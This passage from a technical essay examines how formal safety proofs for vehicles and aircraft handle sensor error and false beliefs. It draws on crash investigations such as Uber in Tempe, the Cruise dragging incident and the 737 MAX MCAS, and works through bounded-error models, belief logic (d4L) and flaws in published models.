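| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For the first four seconds, the software always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. The path of a person walking steadily across a road is easy to predict from a few past positions, but the software kept discarding hers.

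The car had enough room to stop. It was traveling at 44.8 miles per hour and was 243 feet (74 meters) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Its software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared and increase the braking by at most 5 meters per second squared each second. Within those limits, a stop from that speed takes about 42 meters. The false information was therefore essential to the crash by Yang and Ozay's criterion, because a controller with correct information about where Herzberg was going could have stopped the car in time.

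When the software detected the danger, only about 22 meters remained, too little for the car to stop within its braking limits. The software then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It then planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The design relied on the operator to take over, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

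To cover this crash, a safety model would have to account for the pedestrian continuing to walk, whatever label the software gave her. A small bound on position error would not have been enough, because the measured position was not the problem. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate itself, after its engineers had studied the crash.

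### A misjudged collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described the accident in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The technical findings come from the engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis was also part of Cruise's own review.

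A self-driving car has to decide what to do after a collision. It can stay where it is, or it can pull over so that it doesn't block traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports three errors that led this one to pull over:

- It did not know where the woman was. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was outside the view of the lidar that detected objects. A side camera could see her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track her.
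- It took the frontal impact for a side collision.
- It did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

The car was already beside the curb, but it moved off at up to 7.7 miles per hour to reach it. As in Tempe, the investigators found no fault in the sensors.

Pulling over was meant as a safety measure and might have been the right choice after a minor scrape on the side, but it is safe only if nobody is under or directly in front of the car. Martins and colleagues suggest that when a controller's beliefs are unreliable, safety may have to depend on very cautious actions, such as stopping a car. This car had already stopped, and a rule to stay there after any contact with a person would have prevented the dragging if the car had recognized the contact. Stopping in place has its own risks, for example on a railway crossing.

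A position bound at least as wide as a lane could have covered the third error, although a car with so large a bound could hardly drive in city traffic. No position bound could have covered the first error, because such bounds apply only to objects that the software is tracking, and it was not tracking the woman.

### Two robotaxi recalls in 2025

On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, collided with a car in Las Vegas. The car had approached from the side of the road and stopped, but the robotaxi's software predicted that it would keep moving and steered accordingly. By the time the robotaxi braked hard, it could no longer avoid the collision. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles that May. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its self-driving software must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),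 even if the remedy is only a software update.

The robotaxi wrongly predicted what the other car would do, so no bound on the error in measured position or speed would have covered this failure. A dL model could use the choice operator to let the other car either stop or continue, and the robotaxi's action would have to be safe in both cases. The robotaxi would then be more hesitant, because it could no longer plan around its best guess about the other driver.

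Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 robotaxis in the same month because they risked hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating such collisions for a year. An error bound would help if the software saw a chain but misjudged its distance by a few centimeters. If it did not register the chain at all, the case resembles that of the woman under the Cruise car.

### The cases compared with a bounded-error model

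| Case | What the system took to be true | What was true | Action | Covered by a small error bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | The wing is close to a stall | The angle of attack was about 21 degrees lower than the reading | Repeated nose-down trim | No, the error was too large |
| Ethiopian 302 | The wing is close to a stall, and the speed is too low | The angle of attack was up to 59 degrees lower than the reading | Autopilot descent, then nose-down trim | No, the sensor had broken |
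| Tempe | An object is standing still or moving along the next lane | A pedestrian was crossing the road | No braking until too late | No, the label and predicted path were wrong |
| Cruise | The car has had a side collision and is not yet at the curb | A woman was under the car, which was already in the curb lane | Pulling forward | No, the car was not tracking her |
| Zoox | The other car will keep moving | It stopped | Steering on the basis of the wrong prediction | No, the error was a prediction |

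This comparison is weak evidence of how often each type of error occurs, because investigators and regulators concentrate on serious or unusual failures. They rarely report on a car that brakes slightly late because of ordinary sensor noise. Small errors may also do less harm because designers already allow for them.

No public record shows that anyone had formally verified any of these controllers. Boeing did not carry out a fault tree analysis for unwanted MCAS activation, let alone a proof. Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that Uber's test program in Arizona had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. So although these cases show how false inputs cause harm, they are not examples of a safety proof failing.

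A safety proof that assumed perfect information would have missed the fault in MCAS, just as such a proof misses the small aircraft's bad altimeter. The true angle of attack on Lion Air 610 was low, so MCAS would have done nothing in a model that gave it the true angle. If the model had included a sensor that could give any reading, the proof attempt would have failed, with a flight much like Lion Air 610 as the counterexample.

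Boeing's later redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more while the flaps are up. This limits the previously unbounded error in any reading MCAS acts on to less than 5.5 degrees, as long as at least one sensor is right. The error can still be larger if both sensors fail in the same direction.

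## Putting a bounded sensor error into the proof

Sensor errors with a known maximum size are the easiest to include in a dL proof. The modeler adds a variable for the reading, lets it take any value within the error bound of the true value, and makes the controller test the reading instead of the true value. The proof then usually fails for the original controller, and the step that fails shows how much stricter the controller's test has to be.

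### An altimeter in the aircraft model

The repair uses a construction that the small aircraft has not needed so far. The random assignment x := * gives x any real value, and a test straight after it can restrict that value to a range. With r for the altimeter reading and ε for the error bound, both in thousands of feet, the model becomes:

- sense: r := *; ?(alt − ε ≤ r ≤ alt + ε)
- ctrl: (?r > 1; yv := −1) ∪ yv := 1
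- plant: as before

One cycle is now sense; ctrl; plant. The safety condition is still alt > 0, because the aircraft's true altitude, not the altimeter reading, determines whether it hits the ground. The model contains no probabilities, so a proof has to hold for every reading in the range, however unlikely.

When ε is 0.1, or 100 feet, the old proof still works for the climb but fails for the descent. There, the controller's test gives r > 1 and the sensor line gives r ≤ alt + 0.1. Together these imply only that alt > 0.9, so a full second of descent could end almost 100 feet underground. One counterexample is the flight at 950 feet with a reading of 1,040.

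We can find the right threshold by replacing the 1 in the controller's test with an unknown c. A descent then guarantees alt > c − 0.1, and the proof needs alt > 1, so the smallest threshold that works is c = 1.1. The repaired controller descends only if the reading is above 1,100 feet, so it climbs at a reading of 1,040. With symbols in place of numbers, the test is r > T + ε, and one proof covers every error bound ε and every interval T between decisions.

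This margin can raise the altitude the aircraft needs before it can descend by as much as 200 feet. With a perfect altimeter, it could descend from any altitude above 1,000 feet. The designer adds 100 feet in case the reading is too high, and a reading that is too low can add up to another 100. At a true altitude of 1,190 feet, for example, the altimeter could read 1,090, and the aircraft would have to climb. Descent is always available only above 1,200 feet.

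Now suppose the altimeter can be off by 250 feet, but the model still has ε = 0.1. At a true altitude of 900 feet, the altimeter shows 1,150. The controller descends, and a second later the aircraft is 100 feet below ground. The proof is still valid because the sensor line discards every run in which the reading and the true altitude differ by more than 100 feet. The improvement over the perfect-information model is that the assumption is now a number, which an engineer can compare with measurements of the actual altimeter.

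### Robots with inexact position and speed

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) made the same fix for wheeled robots. Their controller follows the dynamic window algorithm, which at each step allows only speeds and curves that let the robot stop in time. These robots can't change speed instantly, so their safety condition must include a stopping distance.

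No controller can rule out every collision with a moving obstacle, since a person can walk into a parked robot. The researchers therefore proved four different kinds of safety. The last column of the table gives the clearance each one requires for a robot that moves at 1 meter per second, accelerates and brakes at up to 1 meter per second squared, and makes a new decision at least every 0.05 seconds. Moving obstacles travel at up to 1 meter per second.

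| Kind of safety | What the robot must ensure | Assumption about obstacles | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches an obstacle | They don't move | 0.60 m |
| Passive | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They have a known top speed | 1.70 m |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | They also have known brakes and reaction times (here 1 m/s² and 0.5 s) | 2.70 m |
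| Passive orientation | It avoids the obstacles it can see and can stop within the area it can see | Those outside its view keep out of its way | 1.70 m from visible obstacles, 0.60 m of visible path |

A bound on position error cannot cover blind areas. Passive orientation safety deals with them partly through its definition of safety. If a child runs in from outside the sensor's view and the moving robot hits her, the robot still counts as safe, provided it stayed within the area it could see when it chose its path.

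For passive safety, the robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's top speed and T the longest time between decisions. (The paper uses ε for this time and Δ for error bounds.) The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest covers the case where the robot accelerates for all of T before it can react, so the gap shrinks and the robot then needs longer to stop. With the numbers above, the three parts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 meters.

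Mitsch and colleagues then added three kinds of uncertainty, one at a time, and proved passive safety for each:

| What is uncertain | Change to the condition | Example | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | – | 1.70 m |
| The robot's location | Add the error bound Δp | Δp = 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
| The robot's speed | Replace v with the measured speed plus Δv | Δv = 0.1 m/s, measured speed 1 m/s | 1.92 m |
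| The force of the brakes | Replace b with bΔa, where Δa is the smallest fraction of the commanded force that takes effect | Δa = 0.8 | 2.10 m |

The speed error requires about twice as much extra room as the location error. A faster robot needs a longer distance to brake and takes longer to stop, which gives the obstacle more time to approach. Combining all three changes in one condition would require about 2.47 meters, or 45 percent more than with perfect information, and the combined model would need its own proof.

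The bounds in these proofs are symbols, so a team that fits a better sensor can use a smaller number without redoing the proofs. But the models still assume some perfect information. The obstacle's position is exact in all of them, and the researchers leave errors in measuring its distance to future work. In the model with an uncertain speed, the robot may stay where it is if its true speed is zero. The researchers argue that a robot should be able to tell when it has stopped. If it couldn't, and the speedometer showed zero at 0.1 meters per second, the robot could coast into an obstacle while treating itself as parked. A reader can find these assumptions of perfect information by checking whether variables in the controller's tests also appear in the equations of motion.

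### What the margins cost in tight spaces

A location error of 10 centimeters hardly matters in an open hall, but it lowers the example robot's speed limit more as obstacles get closer. In a corridor with 1.25 meters of clearance, the robot can satisfy the passive safety condition at up to 0.77 meters per second if it knows its exact location, and up to 0.72 with the error. At a doorway with 0.25 meters of clearance, the limit falls from 0.13 meters per second to 0.04. If the error there can reach 15 centimeters, the condition fails even at a standstill, so the robot is not allowed to start moving.

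The trouble at the doorway comes less from the sensor than from the condition's assumption that the door frame could move toward the robot at 1 meter per second. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which every obstacle has its own top speed. If the frame's top speed is zero, the robot can pass at about 0.35 meters per second even with the location error of 15 centimeters. Assuming that the frame stays still therefore gains more speed here than a perfect location sensor would. But the robot's software then has to tell door frames from people, and such classification can fail. The software in the Uber car in Tempe kept changing its label for a pedestrian until just before the car hit her.

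A robot that never moves satisfies all these safety conditions. The researchers therefore proved separately that a robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. Those proofs use the true position and speed, so they don't show that a robot that keeps all its safety margins would still arrive.

### Automatic repair

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates the repair for models in Event-B, a language that describes a system as a list of events, each with a condition for when it can happen and an effect. The designer writes a controller that is safe with perfect information, then specifies which true states are possible for each perceived one. The software makes two copies of the state, one true and one perceived. It rewrites the conditions of the controller's events to use the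 perceived copy, while their effects and the safety requirement still refer to the true one.

Their example is a pool whose temperature must be between 30 and 40 °C after each controller action. The controller heats the water if it is too cold, cools it if it is too hot, and otherwise makes only changes that keep it within the range. Suppose the thermometer can be off by 3 degrees and shows 29 when the water is at 32. The controller may then heat the water by 11 degrees, which would bring it to 40 if the reading were correct, but the water reaches 43.

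If the sensor can be off by up to 3 degrees, a reading of 29 means the true temperature is between 26 and 32, so either heating or keeping could be the right event. The software creates a new event for each such combination. Three original events can produce up to seven, but the software drops impossible combinations. With a 3-degree error, for example, no reading could come from both water that is too cold and water that is too hot.

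It then tries two repairs. The first, called action-preserving repair, permits only the actions that all the candidate events share. At a reading of 29, heating by 4 to 10 degrees is safe if the true temperature is below 30, and a change of 0 to 8 degrees is safe if it is 30 or above. The new event therefore heats by 4 to 8 degrees, which is safe in both cases. The repaired controller does only what the original could have done in the same true state, so the original safety proof also applies to it.

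The second repair, action-repurposing, is a fallback for when the candidate events have no permitted action in common. Suppose the keeping event may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees, to save energy. At a reading of 27, the water could be as cold as 24, which requires at least 6 degrees of heating, or as warm as 30, where the limit is 4. The repair uses the heating event for all the possible temperatures and restricts it to 6 to 10 degrees, which is safe at all of them but sometimes breaks the energy limit.

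The designer can also leave the error bound as a symbol and solve for the largest value that permits a repair. For the pool with the energy limit, Kobayashi and colleagues found 2 degrees for the first method and 5 for the second. The second limit is 5 because an error of up to 5 degrees either way leaves a 10-degree range of possible temperatures, which only just fits within the safe range of 30 to 40. With a larger error, no single amount of heating or cooling is safe at every possible temperature, and the designer has to buy a better thermometer or relax the requirement.

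The small aircraft has no such limit, because climbing is always safe and a larger error only makes descents rarer. If it also had to stay below 2,100 feet, however, it could climb for a full second only from below 1,100 feet and descend only from above 1,000. The altimeter's error would then have to be under 50 feet, or some readings would leave the controller without a safe action. It therefore helps engineers to check whether one action is safe in every state before they judge how much sensor error a design can tolerate.

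The method has two restrictions that matter for vehicles. It works in discrete steps, with no motion between them. It also assumes that the system perceives its surroundings again after every action, so errors never accumulate. A robot that estimates its position by adding up wheel turns does not meet this assumption.

### Sensors under attack

Someone who tampers with a sensor has no reason to keep its error within the bound. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) lists earlier demonstrations in which researchers manipulated a car's distance measurements by shining a laser into its lidar, led a yacht off course with forged GPS signals, and crashed a quadcopter by interfering with its gyroscopes.

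Their models have separate variables for the physical value and the sensed value, and an assignment that sets the sensed value equal to the physical one. To model an attack, they delete this assignment, so the sensed value can be anything. In the aircraft model, this amounts to deleting the test from the sensor line. No threshold can then make a descent safe, because the altimeter could show 5,000 feet at any altitude. The controller has to use another sensor or always climb.

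When sensors are attacked, whether safety depends on a sensor therefore matters more than how wrong the sensor is. Xiang and colleagues define "robustness of safety", which holds if tampering with a given set of sensors can't affect whether the system is safe. They establish it by comparing the original program with the attacked one, which can work even if nobody has proved the original safe. If the comparison succeeds and the original is safe, the attacked version is too.

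The bounded-error proof also covers deliberate errors within the bound, because it holds for every sequence of readings in the range, including the most harmful one. The unlimited model also describes broken sensors, such as the angle-of-attack vane that a bird probably knocked off on the Ethiopian flight. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX is one of the three case studies in the paper.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

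The test in the sensor line removes runs from the model, and a badly placed test can remove runs that the proof is meant to cover. Both modeling errors that Selvaraj and colleagues describe arise this way. Their example is a car that has to stop before an obstacle.

In each cycle, the model places the obstacle anywhere that leaves the car enough room to brake. This seems fair, because no controller could avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of the bumper. The faulty controller checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle within the next cycle, even at full acceleration. Suppose the car is stationary 1 meter from the obstacle, a cycle lasts 1 second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared and brake at 3. Full acceleration would take the car exactly 1 meter, so the check passes. The car accelerates at 1.8 meters per second squared and ends the cycle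 moving at 1.8 meters per second, when it needs 0.54 meters to stop and has only 0.1.

A real car would crash, but in the model the next cycle has to place the obstacle at least 0.54 meters ahead, so the only remaining runs are those in which the obstacle jumps out of the way. KeYmaera X accepts the proof with the invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle.

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by adding a condition on the invariant. From every state the invariant permits, anything that could really happen in the surroundings must still be possible, such as the obstacle staying where it is. The weak invariant fails this condition. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time, meets it, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve that invariant, so the proof fails, as it should. The proof succeeds for a corrected controller that also checks the braking distance after the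 acceleration.

The second error concerns a safety controller that checks and overrides the requests of the ordinary driving software. The modeler assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther in one cycle than its braking distance. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this already keeps the car from reaching the obstacle, whatever the safety controller does. The modeler can detect this error by deleting the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original established nothing about the controller. Showing that the model has at least one successful run would not reveal the error, because this model has many.

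Modeling the sensor can introduce either error. Suppose that the altimeter doesn't refresh its reading in every cycle, so the modeler lets r either take a new value or keep its old one. In both cases, the usual test then checks that r is within 100 feet of alt. The aircraft is at 1,500 feet with a correct reading, and it descends to 500 feet in one second. If the altimeter hasn't refreshed, a real controller still reads 1,500 and flies the aircraft into the ground. In the model, the old reading is now off by 1,000 feet, so the test discards the run. The proof succeeds because the modeled altimeter always refreshes when its old reading would be off by more than 100 feet. The additional condition on the invariant exposes the mistake, since the reading should be able to stay the same and the test forbids it.

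Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose a modeler wants to study two altimeters that disagree by 150 feet, but leaves in the assumption that each is within 50 feet of the truth. The two can then differ by at most 100 feet, so no run gets past the sensor line, and even an aircraft that always descends can be proved safe. Checking that at least one full cycle is possible does catch this mistake.

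### Where the bound comes from

ε is an assumption of the proof. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking it from the sensor's specification or from experiments. For cameras that feed a neural network, no such specification exists, so engineers have to estimate a bound from data. In every case, someone outside the proof has to be responsible for the value, and no proof attempt will fail because ε is too small. A small ε also makes the vehicle faster and more useful, so the team that wants the vehicle to perform well should not be the only one to choose it.

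When measured errors have no clear maximum, as is often the case, engineers can use a range from a probability distribution, such as two standard deviations, according to Mitsch and colleagues. The guarantee then becomes a probability of safety. If altimeter errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of readings are too high by more than two standard deviations. A controller that takes one independent reading per second would get about 80 such readings an hour. Most would do no harm because the aircraft is rarely near the threshold, but two standard deviations are too few for a flight. Readings too high by more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 1,000 hours, if the bell curve still fits that far from the average. Checking the fit takes millions of measurements.

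A wider bound leaves the system less room to operate, as in the example of the robot at the doorway. Letting the bound vary with the situation can recover some of that room. Suppose an altimeter's error is at most 20 feet plus 2 percent of the altitude. At 30,000 feet it can be off by 620 feet, so a single bound for all altitudes would permit descent only at readings above 1,620 feet. With the varying bound, a reading above 1,040 feet guarantees a true altitude above 1,000. The Event-B method accepts such bounds directly, because the designer specifies the possible true states separately for each perceived state. In dL, the modeler replaces ε in the sensor line with 0.02 + 0.02·alt and proves the model again.

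## Putting the controller's beliefs into the proof

Modelling sensor error as bounded is enough when the controller only compares its latest reading with a threshold. A pilot also remembers earlier readings, draws conclusions from them, and may believe something false. Dynamic doxastic differential dynamic logic (d4L), which Martins and colleagues published in 2019, extends dL so that control decisions can depend on such beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). d4L represents facts and beliefs separately, but a proof still needs an error bound. Some of the published aircraft models also have faults that are easy to overlook.

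### Facts and possible worlds

In dL, a state consists of one value for each variable. In d4L, a state has two main parts. The first is the physical state, which contains the true values, such as the altitude alt. The second is a set of possible worlds, each of which is one way things could be as far as the pilot can tell. The variable alt_a stands for the altitude as the pilot (agent a) perceives it, and it has a value in every possible world. If the pilot believes the aircraft is between 900 and 1,100 feet, the set contains a world for every altitude in that range.

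Two operators describe the pilot's beliefs:

- B(φ), "the pilot believes φ", is true if φ holds in every possible world.
- P(φ), "the pilot considers φ possible", is true if φ holds in at least one.

If the pilot believes the altitude is between 900 and 1,100 feet, B(alt_a > 0.8) is true, B(alt_a > 1) is false and P(alt_a > 1) is true. The aircraft may actually be at 300 feet, because the true altitude doesn't have to be one the pilot considers possible. Logics of belief usually treat one of the possible worlds as the real one. Martins and colleagues keep the physical state separate from these worlds, so that it can change without the pilot noticing.

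Inside B and P, alt_a takes its value from each possible world in turn, while alt always has its true value, so a formula can compare belief with fact. For example, B(alt_a − alt < 0.1) means that in every possible world the perceived altitude is less than 100 feet above the true one. A proof can use this condition even though no pilot could check it.

B(alt > 1) is equivalent to alt > 1 because alt has the same value in every possible world, so a controller that tests B(alt > 1) has perfect information despite the belief operator. The paper notes that designers have no reason to write such formulas. But the slides of a talk by Martins, Platzer and Leite, *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic (d4L) for Belief-Aware Cyber Physical Systems*, use this form in their first example of belief-triggered control, before they introduce variables for perceived values.

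The definition also marks one possible world as the distinguished world. This gives alt_a a value when it appears outside B and P, which can happen in the middle of a proof. The distinguished world doesn't have to match the physical state either.

### How the pilot learns

Physical actions in d4L, such as flying or pressing a button, leave beliefs unchanged. The learning operator L(γ) changes only beliefs. It runs the program γ in every possible world, and all the outcomes form the new set of possible worlds.

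| Program | Effect on the possible worlds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L(alt_a := 2) | Gives alt_a the same value in all of them | The pilot becomes sure that the altitude is 2,000 feet |
| L(alt_a := *) | Makes every value of alt_a possible | The pilot discards all beliefs about altitude |
| L(?alt_a > 1) | Deletes those where the test fails | The pilot rules out altitudes of 1,000 feet or less |
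| L(γ₁; γ₂) | Applies γ₁, then γ₂ | The pilot discards old beliefs, then takes in a reading |
| L(γ₁ ∪ γ₂) | Keeps the outcomes of both | The pilot knows that one of two things happened, but not which |

If a pilot bumps the autopilot switch without noticing, the program is just autopilot := 1. If the pilot notices, the learning step L(autopilot_a := 1) follows. If only the learning step runs, the pilot wrongly believes that the autopilot is on. Beliefs can affect the physical world only through the controller's tests, because d4L doesn't allow perceived values in physical assignments.

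The last row of the table needs care because L(γ₁ ∪ γ₂) is different from L(γ₁) ∪ L(γ₂). Suppose an altimeter shows 5,000 feet but may be broken. If it works, the altitude is within 100 feet of the reading, a condition we call "near". If it's broken, the reading is worthless.

- L(?near ∪ ?true) describes a pilot who can't tell whether the altimeter works. The first option keeps only the worlds close to 5,000 feet, but the second keeps all of them, so the pilot still considers 500 feet possible.
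- L(?near) ∪ L(?true) describes a pilot who always knows whether the altimeter works. A proof has to cover both cases, but in the first one the pilot can rely on the reading.

The pilot is uncertain in the first program, while only the modeler is uncertain in the second. Platzer and Martins draw this distinction on a project poster, *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*: "Learning about two possibilities is different than two possibilities for learning!"

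Learned choices need a different proof rule from ordinary choices in dL. In ordinary dL, to prove that some run of α ∪ β reaches a goal, it is enough to show that some run of α does. To prove that learning α ∪ β produces a belief, we must show that learning α and learning β would each produce it. For example, learning ?near makes the pilot believe "near", but learning ?near ∪ ?true does not.

After a learned test such as L(?alt_a > 1), the pilot believes that the altitude is above 1,000 feet and no longer considers lower altitudes possible. If the proof kept an earlier fact such as "the pilot considers 500 feet possible", it would contain a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The rule for learned tests therefore drops every fact of this form, written P(φ). Some of these facts may still be true, but according to the slides it is hard to know which ones to keep. The rule is safe,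 but it can discard a fact that a proof needs.

Martins and colleagues proved that all their rules are sound, meaning they never lead from true formulas to a false one. CPS-VO's *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, a page on a research portal about the same project, describes assignment to perceived values as the main obstacle, because a perception can have many values at once. Real numbers caused another problem, because related logics have rules that list one condition for each possible world, which is impossible when there is a world for every altitude in a range. To the researchers' knowledge, theirs was the first set of proof rules for changing beliefs that can handle such a range.

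### From a belief to a safe descent

In d4L, a safety claim has an extra program for observation:

pre → [(obs; ctrl; plant)*] safe

The paper's main proof uses the following aircraft model, where T is again the longest time between decisions and ε is the error bound:

- obs: L(alt_a := *; ?alt_a − alt < ε)
- ctrl: (?B(alt_a − T − ε > 0); yv := −1) ∪ (?P(alt_a − T − ε ≤ 0); yv := 1)
- plant: as before, but with t < T instead of t ≤ 1

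The pilot first discards old beliefs about altitude and then learns that the perceived altitude is less than ε above the true one. The pilot descends if every altitude the pilot considers possible is above T + ε and climbs if at least one is not, so exactly one of the two tests succeeds in any state.

As before, the invariant is that the aircraft is above ground. Climbing preserves it, and showing this takes no reasoning about beliefs. For the descent, the proof goes through these steps:

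1. After the observation, alt_a − alt < ε holds in every possible world, so alt > alt_a − ε does too.
2. The test for descent succeeded, so alt_a − ε > T also holds in every possible world.
3. Together, these give B(alt > T).
4. That formula contains only physical variables, so it is equivalent to alt > T.
5. The aircraft descends at a speed of 1 for less than T seconds from an altitude above T, so it stays above ground. This step is ordinary dL.

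With T = 1 and an error bound of 100 feet, a pilot who descends believes the altitude is above 1,100 feet, and the proof shows that the true altitude is above 1,000 feet.

Step 4 seems to turn a belief into a fact. It can do so because the observation in step 1 relates every possible world to the true altitude through the assumed bound on the altimeter's error. As in plain dL, the proof therefore gives no assurance about a flight on which the error exceeds that bound.

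However, the proof is easy to divide into two parts. The first uses the controller's beliefs to establish alt > T, and the second uses alt > T to show that the flight is safe. If engineers replace the altimeter with another instrument, they need to redo only the first part, as long as it still establishes alt > T.

### Checking the published aircraft models

The proof is correct, but its descent steps don't apply to any flight in the model. Martins and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their definition of the learning operator. When the pilot discards old beliefs, every real number becomes a possible altitude. The learned test then deletes only the altitudes that are too high. At a true altitude of 5,000 feet, with an error bound of 100 feet, the pilot still considers every altitude below 5,100 feet possible, including 500 feet and altitudes below ground. The pilot therefore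 never believes it is safe to descend, and the aircraft can only climb.

The safety formula is true, but a controller that always climbs would also satisfy it. A modeler can find this kind of mistake by trying to prove that at least one run includes a descent, and here that proof would fail.

Example 2, an earlier model in the paper, has the opposite fault. Its observation is L(?alt − alt_a < ε), with the two altitudes swapped, and the pilot descends if B(alt_a − ε > 1). This bound limits how far the perceived altitude can be below the true one, but the danger is that it is too high. Suppose the aircraft is at 500 feet and the pilot is certain that it is at 5,000. Then alt − alt_a is −4.5 (in thousands of feet), which is less than any positive ε, so the observation doesn't correct the pilot's belief. The pilot descends for a second, and the aircraft ends up 500 feet underground. The safety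 formula is therefore false for this model. The paper doesn't claim to prove it, and the main proof has the altitudes in the right order.

A third version, which the slides mark as verified, has the right order but leaves out the step that discards old beliefs. Each observation can then only delete possible worlds. Suppose the aircraft is at 5,000 feet and the pilot correctly considers only this altitude possible. After a descent of 900 feet, the pilot still believes the aircraft is at 5,000 feet, which is now far outside the error bound. The next observation deletes this last world. By the definition of L, a run continues only if the distinguished world remains, so the run ends with the aircraft still in midair. The formula is true because the model contains no descent from this state that continues long enough to go wrong.

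The paper's Example 4 has a two-sided bound, which fixes the main problem. Its observation is

L(alt_a := *; ?(alt_a − alt)² ≤ ε²)

The pilot now considers every altitude from alt − ε to alt + ε possible, and no others. The controller from the main proof then permits descent when the lowest possible altitude is above T + ε, which means alt > T + 2ε. With the usual numbers, the aircraft can descend from above 1,200 feet, and the five-step proof still works. The lowest possible altitude already allows for the error, so the controller's extra ε is unnecessary. The simpler test B(alt_a > T) would safely permit descent from above 1,100 feet.

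Even this model has no altimeter reading. The possible altitudes are always centered on the true one, so the pilot's test gives the same result as comparing the true altitude with 1,200 feet. With a real altimeter, the decision near the threshold would depend on the reading. The modeler can add a reading r by choosing it within ε of alt, as in the plain dL model, and making the pilot's possible altitudes those within ε of r instead of alt. The test B(alt_a > T) then succeeds when r > T + ε, as in plain dL.

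### A pilot who remembers earlier readings

The belief set becomes more useful when the pilot keeps old beliefs and updates them. In the model with a reading, this means the pilot no longer discards beliefs before each observation, and after each flight the program L(alt_a := alt_a + yv·t) shifts every possible altitude by the distance flown.

Suppose the altimeter shows 1,150 feet, so the altitude is between 1,050 and 1,250 feet. A moment later, at the same altitude, it shows 1,060. Based on the second reading alone, the altitude could be anywhere from 960 to 1,160 feet, so the pilot may not descend. A pilot who remembers the first reading knows the altitude is in the overlap of the two ranges, from 1,050 to 1,160 feet, and may descend.

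This is safe if the true altitude is one of the possible altitudes at the start. Shifting the set keeps the true altitude in it, and a reading within the error bound never removes it. In the proof, the distinguished world can represent the true altitude, so that its value of alt_a always equals alt. The altitude is therefore above T whenever the pilot believes it is.

Memory also makes a wrong bound more harmful. A reading 250 feet too high can rule out the true altitude, and later correct readings won't restore it. If the true altitude is 900 feet, a reading of 1,150 followed by a correct one leaves no possible altitude. The model excludes this case, but real software would need a rule for it.

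Plain dL can represent the same pilot with two extra variables, for the lowest and highest possible altitudes. Two variables aren't enough when the possible altitudes don't form a single range. For example, if the pilot doesn't know which of two pressure settings the altimeter has, a reading of 2,000 feet could mean an altitude near 2,000 or near 1,100 feet. A learned choice describes both possibilities directly, whereas in plain dL the modeler would have to track each range separately.

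### Whether explicit beliefs are worth the effort

Martins and colleagues concede that their aircraft example is simple enough to rewrite in plain dL. The modeler turns alt_a into an ordinary variable, removes L from the observation and B and P from the controller, and gets essentially the bounded-error model. But the rewritten controller behaves differently. Each run has one perceived altitude, so an aircraft at 5,000 feet with a correct reading can descend, whereas the pilot in the original model has to consider every altitude below 5,100 feet and never descends.

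The paper's first argument for d4L is clarity. Its example is a pilot who wants to stay near or above a cruising altitude A. The pilot descends at full speed if B(alt_a − T − ε > A), and at half speed if P(alt_a − T − ε > A). In plain dL, the second test becomes alt_a − T + ε > A. A reader can easily miss that this formula is about a possibility, and a modeler can easily get the sign of ε wrong.

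The translation is slightly off if alt_a stands for a reading. For a pilot who considers every altitude within ε of the reading possible, the belief test permits the slow descent at readings above A + T, while the plain version permits it above A + T − ε. This supports their warning about rewriting beliefs by hand. But the belief version also has a mistake. It allows the pilot to climb only if B(alt_a − T − ε ≤ 0), so if the cruising altitude is 30,000 feet, a pilot at 20,000 feet has no permitted action. Together with the faults in the aircraft models, this suggests that belief operators make the intention easier to read but don't prevent modeling mistakes.

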